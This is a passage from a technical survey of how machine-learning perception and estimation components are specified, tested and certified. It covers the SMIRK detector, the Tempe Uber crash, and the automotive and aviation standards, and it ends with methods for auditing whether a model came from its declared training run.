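| The same task, with a larger network trained on more images | 30 copies of BiT | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 100 versions of the language model BERT | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession: from 0.3 to 0.7 |
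| Predicting acute kidney injury in hospital | 15 models, from 3 network types | Scores from 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more widely spread scores after changes to the recorded time of day and the selection of blood tests |

The spread in accuracy between copies matters more here than the drop, since nobody would expect a network to do well on heavily pixelated photographs. Copies with nearly the same score on the ordinary test differed considerably on the stress test, and the ordinary score did not reliably predict which copy would do better on the artificially damaged photographs.

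The result most relevant to a car's camera comes from retinal images. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable confidence estimates on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates differed clearly on the fifth. The evidence from skin images is weaker. The variation was hard to attribute to chance in only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

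Underspecification is different from a flaw in the data. As an example of a data flaw, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improves the score on such data, so retraining would tend to produce the same fault. An underspecified procedure can produce many models with equal scores. A good model may be among them, but the developers would get it only by luck.

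In *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), Jordan found that repeated training runs on standard image collections hardly differ in their true accuracy on images of the same kind, and that most of the differences in their test-set scores are due to chance. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn trained models to agree on the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled images from new conditions. This is a useful way to expose the ambiguity, but a person still has to label a few of the disputed images to choose between the models.

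D'Amour and colleagues likewise recommend stress tests designed around the requirements of each application. They expect that models can meet extra constraints without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model without access to the time of day did as well on the ordinary test as the original. They treat a stress-test result as evidence about one trained model, not about its design, so a manufacturer that retrains a detector should repeat the tests even if it changes only the random seed.

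### SMIRK and its requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through every step from requirement to evidence for one pedestrian detector. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. A few fixed rules then check that the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

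The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages run from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to the finished system. They produce 34 documents and other items of evidence. Together, these make up a safety case, which is a structured argument that the component is safe enough for a stated use.

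The system requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something else ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal and the driver can do nothing about it. The team wrote one requirement for the learned component for each danger:

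- It shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
- It shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

The requirement to reject false positives explicitly mentions the training data, so here the data are part of the specification. But the requirement poorly expresses "only if", because a traffic cone might resemble a pedestrian in the training data. The safety cage also can't distinguish unfamiliar false positives from unfamiliar people, so it rejects both.

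The team defined "pedestrian" by listing the eight suitable figures in the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in different clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. In the operational design domain, at most one of them is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic, in clear daylight. The requirements cover only upright people, so SMIRK need not detect someone who has fallen onto the road. These restrictions make "pedestrian" precise by excluding most of the difficult cases.

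The images must meet twenty data requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, they must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, and the box marking a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. A table links each requirement for the component to the data requirements that support it, which restores part of the traceability that learned components normally lose. It also lets outsiders find gaps. For example, one data requirement is that the images include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, but all the scenarios listed for generating pedestrian images have speeds between 1 and 4 metres per second, so none includes a pedestrian standing still.

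### What the tests found

The developers trained the detector on two of the men and one of the women. Engineers from another company then tested it on another woman, the boy and the construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the training data. Using new figures and outside testers makes the results more credible than an ordinary random split would.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
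|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK did not meet all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it did. The specification requires that 99 per cent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, but the results table sets the limit at 3 per cent failures. With the safety cage, 2.3 per cent of sequences failed. Without the cage, SMIRK would meet the 99 per cent requirement but break the one on false positives. One of the two limits may be a typing error, but an assessor would have to ask which limit the team intended.

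The averages also do not show that 92 per cent of the misses added by the safety cage were of the construction worker. The cage raised the number of missed images of him from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The cage probably rejected him because he looked too unlike the three people in the training data. SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the cage has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

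Detection was even worse when people were partly outside the picture, and the full system missed the person in 22 per cent of those images. SMIRK could easily meet the 7 per cent limit because it applies to all images together. With a separate requirement for each group, both weaknesses would have counted as failures.

The limit on false positives has a different weakness. The testers counted a detection as false if the overlap between the network's box and the correct one was less than half the area the two boxes covered together. With the cage active, no cones, cubes or other shapes got through, and the remaining false positives were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. Braking for these pedestrians would have been right, so the false-positive figure is a poor measure of ghost braking.

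Tests of the whole system came closer to the original requirement. The team selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement was only to brake. SMIRK also passed all 13 scenarios with simple shapes by not braking, and it passed all 38 scenarios again when the team varied the numbers in them by up to 10 per cent.

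### What the safety case takes for granted

The AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct. The wider safety process is supposed to check them beforehand. This division of work is reasonable, but it means that even a complete AMLAS safety case can't reveal a missing system-level requirement.

The simulator also made it hard to specify what is *not* a pedestrian. Real roads are full of dogs, bins and road signs, but nothing appears in a simulation unless someone adds it. The training data included cylinders as negative examples, and the test data included the other four basic shapes. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to write data requirements for such examples. They did not cover deliberate attacks, interaction with a car's other assistance systems, or how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle,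 and they warn against using SMIRK in one.

SMIRK is unusually auditable because anyone can inspect its code, safety evidence and data. Achieving this was harder than the team expected. None of the partners wanted to host the 185 gigabytes of data long-term, so the team had to negotiate with a national non-profit organisation to store it. The companies feared liability, so the project largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. An auditor can therefore trace a change back to the requirements, but often cannot identify the company responsible for it.

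### The missing requirement in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the software did.

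The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". It changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, to "other" at 1.5 seconds and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds.

The wrong labels mattered because the software used an object's class to predict where it would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Each time the class changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it failed to detect that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. It did not determine that she was fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid hard braking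 after false alarms.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned a likely goal, such as crossing the road, only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It would therefore not have assigned her the goal of crossing even if it had classified her correctly, although it could have projected her path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

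The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The missing requirement, that the software shall allow for people crossing anywhere, was easy to specify. More labelled images of pedestrians might have improved the classification, but they would not have changed the software's assumption about where people cross.

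Some useful requirements don't need the word "pedestrian". For example, the car could be required to slow down for any large object whose measured movement will bring it into the car's path. This requirement would have applied to Herzberg under every label the software gave her. But it would cause more unnecessary braking, which SMIRK's hazard analysis also treats as potentially fatal.

### Partial specifications

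In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki suggest that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". They propose requiring partial specifications of such functions wherever possible, instead of complete ones. For example, if a partial specification limits pedestrians to less than 9 feet tall, the system can discard any detection of a taller one.

This rule states a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. Such conditions can expose false positives, but they can't reveal a missed pedestrian, because many things under 9 feet tall are not pedestrians. To find misses, developers would need a sufficient condition, a description that guarantees something is a pedestrian, which raises the grounding problem again. SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians has the same limit.

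*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a more common compromise, in which developers specify what the training data must contain. SMIRK's data requirements are an example. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki also want such requirements, but doubt that better training data alone can make errors rare enough for the most critical functions, because there are too many possible situations. They suggest also using several detectors with different designs and training data, or limiting the learned component to a fixed set of safe actions.

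### Human vision as the yardstick

Another approach relies on people's ability to recognise the object instead of defining it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's either. To turn this into a testable requirement, they first define a measure, Δᵥ, of how much an image has changed to the human eye. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and otherwise 1 minus an established score for how much visual information survives.

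They then asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. From the answers they estimated how much change people tolerate. For frost, a system's accuracy must not fall as long as Δᵥ is at most 0.84. Formally,

m(altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t) ≥ m(original images)

where m is the system's accuracy and t is the human limit. A separate requirement says that the system must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, up to a limit of 0.91 for frost. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answers, so they can use unlabelled images.

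Hu and colleagues applied the requirements to 13 trained image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. Local robustness usually covers only changes too small for people to notice. Their method improves on it by using evidence to justify a much larger range of changes.

The requirement is still only a partial specification. A detector that misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in clear images could also miss 30 per cent in frost and still comply. The requirement covers changes to a given image, not new kinds of people or behaviour, so testing against it would not reveal that a dataset lacks wheelchair users. It also applies to single images, whereas the software in Tempe failed over several seconds. The published limits come from recognising cars, so a manufacturer would need new experiments for pedestrians.

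### The road-vehicle standards

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions. The newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, as in Tempe. Tambon and colleagues say it accounts for the possibility that an algorithm may work as trained but not as intended, but they found no strict criteria in it for problems such as unfamiliar inputs.

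ISO/PAS 8800, which Borg and colleagues had listed as a future standard, was published in December 2024. It specifically addresses AI in road vehicles and builds on both standards. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the datasets and manage them throughout their life, and support the result with an assurance argument. It also covers monitoring after the vehicle is on the road, which could reveal missing requirements.

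SMIRK's developers did much of this before the standard existed, so their experience suggests what the standard can achieve. Its requirements should make it harder to leave an assumption about crosswalks unexamined, and they give an assessor documents to check for one. But the standard doesn't define a pedestrian or set a general limit on how many pedestrians a car may miss. Each manufacturer has to choose its own definition and limits and persuade an assessor that they are good enough.

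## The draft aviation rules for learned components

Since 2019 a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the body that publishes ARP4754A, has worked on a standard for learned components in aviation. It began by listing the problems with the existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "Statement of Concerns" also known as AIR6988 or, in Europe, ER-022.

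The committee later summarized these concerns in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA. Existing standards are based on the assumptions that engineers work from requirements, that people design software that others can explain and audit, and that source code can be traced to what the system has to do. A learned component breaks all three, which correspond closely to specifiability, auditability and the traceability that verification relies on. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement also included the question of how a component with a statistical error rate can work safely alongside conventional systems that don't have one.

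The committee's draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It leaves the existing standards unchanged and adds a process for the part they don't cover.

### A second V

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from system requirements to code, and the right side goes up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. The draft adds a V for the learning before this one. In the learning V, the team writes requirements for the learned component, collects data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second V, the team turns the trained model into software or hardware under the existing standards. Together the two Vs form a W, which EASA's guidance also uses.

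The learned component, which the draft calls a machine-learning constituent, includes the data processing around the model, such as the scaling of its inputs. The first V covers learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA divides this work into numbered objectives, using the prefixes DM for data management and LM for learning. The table gives examples.

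| Step | Property it mainly serves | Evidence | EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the component | Specifiability | Requirements and operational design domain, with a record of their validation | DM-01: include edge cases in the domain |
| Data management | Specifiability, auditability | Data requirements, datasets, records of origin and labelling | DM-07, DM-08: define data quality and verify the data |
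| Model design and training | Auditability | Model architecture, trained parameters, record of training runs | LM-03: identify the training environment |
| Learning verification | Verifiability | Results on independent data, evidence of robustness | LM-02, LM-05: set performance measures and test against them; LM-04: give generalisation bounds |
| Implementation | Verifiability | Code, traces and tests under DO-178C, or the hardware equivalent | LM-06: document every change to the trained model |
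| Comparison with the trained model | Verifiability | Proof or tests that performance has survived | LM-06: show that the changes did no harm |

Two teams have published attempts to follow drafts of the standard. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) focuses on requirements and implementation. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) built a ground-based camera system that detects drones near sensitive sites, and their paper, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, describes more of the data work.

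### Requirements without a right answer for each input

Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic assumptions. Valot and colleagues instead use a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. They assume the estimator needs level C.

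The right weight for each set of readings can't be written down, so the requirements are statistical. The average error on an independent test set must be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, and the estimates must explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in the true weights (R² > 0.8).

These limits allow rare large errors. Suppose a helicopter has a maximum take-off weight of 6,000 kilograms and its actual weights have a standard deviation of 600 kilograms. An estimator that is exact on 99 take-offs and wrong by 1,500 kilograms on the hundredth has an average error of 0.25 per cent and an R² of about 94 per cent, so it easily meets the limits.

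Another requirement partly makes up for this. With at least 99 per cent probability, the true average error over the whole operational design domain must lie within 5 per cent of the measured one. Valot and colleagues base this on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent errors is roughly normally distributed. If the errors have mean m and standard deviation s, the number of test take-offs needed is about

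n = (2.576 · s / (0.05 · m))²

When s equals m, this gives about 2,650 take-offs. For the estimator with one large error in a hundred, s is about ten times m, and the number rises to roughly 260,000. A team with a smaller test set would fail the requirement, provided the set contained enough of the rare errors to show how large s is.

The remaining requirements are closer to those for ordinary software. The component must report when its inputs are outside the domain, no calculation may overflow, and the estimate must take less than a millisecond. Changing every input by the smallest step the computer can represent must change the output by less than a thousandth of its range.

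Validation still depends on people noticing problems that the requirements miss. The estimator's specified range ends at the maximum take-off weight, and the model caps its output there. It would therefore underestimate the weight of an overloaded helicopter, even if the software met every requirement. That might be acceptable for some uses, but a reviewer should ask about it.

Valot and colleagues also allow developers to exclude parts of the domain where data are scarce or the model performs poorly. This is safer than using the model there, but the model's weaknesses can then shape its specification. An auditor would want to see which limits the team set before training and which it added afterwards.

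### Turning the domain into data

Belcaid and colleagues began with scenarios from experts, such as a drone half a metre wide approaching at one metre per second on a clear winter afternoon. They used these to derive a domain for the whole system, then translated that domain into properties of images. One property was that drones should appear equally often in every part of the image. The system also has a radar that would normally point the camera at the drone, but the team chose not to rely on it.

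The data didn't meet this requirement, because 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image. A network trained on them might have become biased towards the centre and missed drones entering from the side. The team pasted each image into a larger one and cut out a new window at a random position around the object, which made the objects' positions uniform. Together with other alterations, such as changes in brightness, this more than tripled the size of the dataset.

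The written data requirement exposed a fault that a test set with the same bias would have hidden. But the correction added no new drones or flights, so the larger dataset contains much less new information than its size suggests. The team split the data into training, validation and test sets at the end. Unless all versions of an original image stay in the same set, the test set will include near copies of training images and the results will look too good.

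EASA also expects evidence that the domain has no gaps. One method it suggests, described in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), is to divide the domain into boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. Daedalean did something similar with three position parameters and 1,000 boxes. With ten intervals for each of its 14 parameters, the weight estimator would need 100 trillion boxes, even if no parameter changed during the recording. Developers of such a component have to show that the conditions in most of the boxes can't occur in flight, or find another argument for coverage.

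### Training and learning verification

For the training step, EASA mainly wants records. Developers should document the whole path from raw data to final model, so that an auditor can trace how each version was made. They must also identify the hardware and software they trained on. If they want to rely on the claim that their training process reliably produces safe models, they have to qualify those tools, which means showing that the tools are trustworthy. EASA would rather they relied on the training environment as little as possible and concentrated on the frozen model.

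That makes learning verification the most important and hardest step in the first V. Developers must test the model on independent data, show that it tolerates small disturbances, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs. The bounds that EASA's MLEAP project tried for deep networks were inconclusive. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) says that statistical testing alone can't satisfy the objectives, which require evidence across the entire domain, including edge cases. Formal proof can supply such evidence for small networks, but the process gives developers no reliable way to produce it for large ones.

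### From trained model to flying software

DO-178C starts from high-level software requirements. At the start of the second V, Valot and colleagues found it unclear how these relate to the requirements for the learned component, so they decided to treat the two as the same. The limit of 3 per cent on the average error therefore becomes a software requirement, and testers check it statistically.

The team then had to adapt the network to an aircraft computer. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the time steps in order and keeps a running memory. At each step the memory changes according to

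c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

where c_{t−1} is the old memory, c̃_t is the new information, and f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each to keep. The usual formula for f_t and i_t contains an exponential function, which is slow to compute. The original design also put no upper limit on c̃_t, so the memory could keep growing and the team could not easily rule out an overflow. Valot and colleagues replaced these functions with simple ones that cut off values outside a fixed range. If c̃_t can't exceed 1, for example, the memory can't exceed 25 after 25 steps.

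The draft requires comparing the deployed model with the trained one because of changes like these. Valot and colleagues chose the strictest criterion, that both must give bit-for-bit identical outputs. The test results for the trained model then apply to the deployed one without allowance for rounding. Tests can confirm identical outputs only for the inputs tried, but here reviewers can also read the code, because it implements a short list of known equations. This criterion also requires the team to make changes such as the new cut-off functions before the final training.

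The drone detector could not easily meet such a criterion. To make the detector faster, Belcaid and colleagues tried storing its numbers in 16 bits, which generally alters the outputs slightly. A team that does this must show that the altered detector still meets its performance requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers can't check this separately for each piece of software or hardware, and must assess the model after integrating it.

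Valot and colleagues keep the trained parameters in a separate data file, which DO-178C permits under certain conditions. They can then retrain the model without verifying the code again, which saves a lot of work. But the file determines nearly everything about the model's estimates, so they would have to repeat the learning verification after retraining.

### Limits of the first issue

The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning with a model that doesn't change in service. It applies up to level C for aircraft and equivalent levels for air traffic systems, so applicants can't use it if the hazard assessment puts a component at level A or B. A runway camera system that advises a pilot needs level C, so developers could certify it under the draft, but they couldn't certify one that lands the aircraft on its own.

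Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA sets the same limit for the first applications it will accept, because aviation has little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance techniques for the most critical uses. To limit risk while the technology is new, the committee excludes models that keep learning.

Even level C is much more demanding than level D, the easiest case. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) compared a machine-learning workflow with DO-178C's objectives and found that neither traceability nor verification prevented compliance at level D. Unlike level D, level C calls for low-level requirements, the detailed ones from which programmers write code, and no person writes these for a trained network.

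The draft covers only supervised learning, so it also excludes some safeguards. Valot and colleagues' system includes a second learned model that detects unfamiliar inputs. This model is trained without labels, so the developers would need to agree on a separate approach with the authority. The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue. It has also started separate work on human factors and information security, which the first issue leaves out.

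### Where the drafts stand

The standard, ED-324, is late. In 2024 Belcaid and colleagues expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE ran an open consultation from 1 August to mid-September. The committee then aimed for June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that on 2 October EUROCAE's page described it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had been published. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, reports with worked examples and supporting information should follow in June 2027.

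EASA has meanwhile issued its own guidance as a series of "concept papers". They are not binding, but EASA can refer to them when it agrees conditions with an applicant. The first, in December 2021, covered AI that assists people (level 1), and Issue 2, in March 2024, added AI that works with people as a team (level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. The proposed Issue 3, dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3, which covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA's page still listed the document as a proposal on 5 December.

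Binding rules are further off. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal contains general standards, and EASA promised to follow it in 2026 with a second proposal applying them to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that the second proposal was still to come.

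Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA's main worry about ED-324 is whether it will be ready in time to support this rulemaking. If it isn't, EASA may have to write general rules without an agreed industry method for meeting them.

### The FAA's objection

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA instead plans to apply existing rules wherever they are adequate and to learn from individual projects, starting with less critical uses. It distinguishes frozen models ("learned AI") from those that adapt in service ("learning AI"). FAA regulations already require any aircraft system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, however it was developed.

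The agency therefore objects that ED-324 concentrates on how developers made a model and too little on the model they actually deploy. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

- Precision: how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- Behaviour: what the model does inside its operational design domain (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour).
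- Expected error: a statistical measure of how wrong its predictions will be.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when an input changes.
- Data completeness: whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs.

The draft rules define unintended behaviour narrowly. The Boeing network's failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft would count as unintended behaviour only if the encounter lay outside the network's domain. Inside the domain, it would count as an error, which could go unnoticed if the network performed well on average.

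Defenders of the process answer that nobody can judge a learned model from its outputs alone. EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The committee told the FAA that its draft also sets performance requirements and error limits, and requires more evidence when a failure would be more severe.

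The defenders are right that the value of a test result depends on how it was obtained, since only records of the process can show how often the developers used the test set. But the FAA is also right that the evidence has to concern the particular model that will fly, because D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that a flawless process can produce both a good model and a bad one.

The two positions are closer in practice than they appear. Three of the FAA's characteristics (precision, expected error and data completeness) can't be assessed without suitable data, and the authority has to know where those data came from. The weight estimator's requirements, which follow ED-324, already cover expected error, confidence and one narrow kind of sensitivity. A developer could probably use much of the same evidence for both authorities, but would have to organise it differently for each.

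Until the two authorities agree, a company may have to certify the same component twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to accept ED-324, as both accept DO-178C. In the meantime, they advise developers to build components that can satisfy whichever authority is stricter on each point.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more thorough alternative to prescribed processes. An applicant would argue, with evidence, that a product has three Overarching Properties:

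- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

For the overspeed warning written as code, intent means that 340 knots is the right threshold, and correctness means that the warning sounds above it. The forgotten debugging line that mutes the warning above 400 knots violates correctness. A forgotten line that slowed another system would violate innocuity. Intent roughly combines specifiability with validation, and correctness depends on verifiability. None of the three is the same as auditability, though a written argument gives an outsider something definite to check.

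In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for the FAA on a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and its angle to the runway. A flight management system combines the results and sends commands to the autopilot. A mistake could be catastrophic, so they assume level A, which ED-324 doesn't cover.

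The study used an existing small network trained on about 179,000 flight-simulator images of one runway. Its mean squared error for position and angle combined was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. Networks trained only on morning or afternoon images did far worse at night.

The example requirements show how easily intent can fail. The main one requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway when it receives a suitable image, but it sets no limit on the error, so nobody could tell whether the night-time results meet it. Paul and colleagues offer their requirements as illustrations, but a real applicant would have to set such limits before arguing for correctness.

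Innocuity was the hardest property to apply because, unlike with ordinary code, reviewers can't pick out the parts of a neural network that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore proposed looking for harmful behaviour instead. Developers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then address each with a requirement on the network or on the systems that receive its output. The list includes wrong answers to normal images, even though every network will occasionally give one.

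This is a sensible substitute, but it works only if the list of failures is complete. Paul and colleagues conclude that once developers have dealt with every identified failure, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact, but they acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list complete. Innocuity is meant to protect against behaviour nobody thought of, and the revised version loses much of that protection.

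One safeguard has a similar weakness. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the networks share a gap in their training data, as Daedalean's four do, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the system will not announce a failure.

The property-based approach also requires evidence about the development process. To argue for intent, developers must show that the training data suit the operating conditions, and the argument for correctness includes conditions on the training process. Paul and colleagues also want separate data for developing the network and for qualifying it, so that neither influences the other. An authority would have to inspect much the same records as under ED-324.

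They consider the approach promising but say that much work remains. They don't yet know how to define an abnormal input precisely enough to filter it out, or how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complex conditions. They also can't assign a network a failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, so it is difficult to decide how much protection the rest of the aircraft must provide.

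## Checking a training run after the fact

An auditor who receives a finished model may want to check the developer's claim that it came from a certain dataset, program and settings. Aviation's configuration records and the documentation that some laws require state these details but do not prove them. A dishonest developer may have skipped some of the declared data or added undeclared data, such as a few examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden reaction to a particular input).

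### Why the finished weights do not settle it

Different training data can produce exactly the same model parameters, or weights, so inspecting the weights can't always establish which data was used. This can happen even in a model with a single weight, w, that learns to predict one number. Its error on an example with the right answer y is (w − y)². The gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training moves w, is 2(w − y). The training algorithm averages the gradients over a small batch of examples and moves w a little in the opposite direction.

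A batch with the answers 1 and 3 has the same average gradient, 2(w − 2), as a batch with the answers 2 and 2. Both batches therefore move w by the same amount from any starting point. A developer who trained on one can claim to have trained on the other, and all the intermediate weights and the final weight will be consistent with the false claim.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied whether developers can prove that they have removed a person's data from a neural network. In their experiments, they replaced the batches containing the data in the training record with others that had nearly the same average gradient. The altered record described a training run without the person's data, although the model had not changed. They conclude that no sequence of weights can prove the absence of certain data,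 and that outsiders can audit only the procedure.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect current data forgeries because their gradients differ too much from the originals. But this works only if the verifier can recompute the gradients very precisely.

The proof therefore has to come from records that the developer made during training and can no longer change. A common way to fix a record is to publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the record changes. The developer can keep the record private and show it to an auditor later.

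### Running the training again

The simplest check is to repeat the training and compare the results. The auditor needs the data, the program, the settings and the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues got noticeably different models by changing only the seed.

Even with the same seed, two processors can produce different weights, because computers round after every addition. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

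- From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.
- Starting with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the result to 16 bits. They get 23.375 or 23.390625, depending on the order of addition. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently.

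These differences grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If every step enlarged a difference by 1 per cent, an error of 10⁻⁸ would reach 1 after about 1,850 steps. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing the last bit of one initial weight led to a substantially different final model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that two networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of predictions after one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training, compared with 5.19 per cent when the networks had entirely different seeds. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sensitivity is greatest at the start of training and falls quickly afterwards.

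So an honest developer can fail this check. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated a 78,000-step training run of the image classifier ResNet-20 with the same initial weights, data order and settings. The new weights were almost as far from the original ones (96 per cent of the distance) as those of an independently trained model. The software's "deterministic" mode reduced this to 57 per cent, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The mode did not help with the larger ResNet-50. However, when they repeated only one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 per cent.

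### Proof-of-learning

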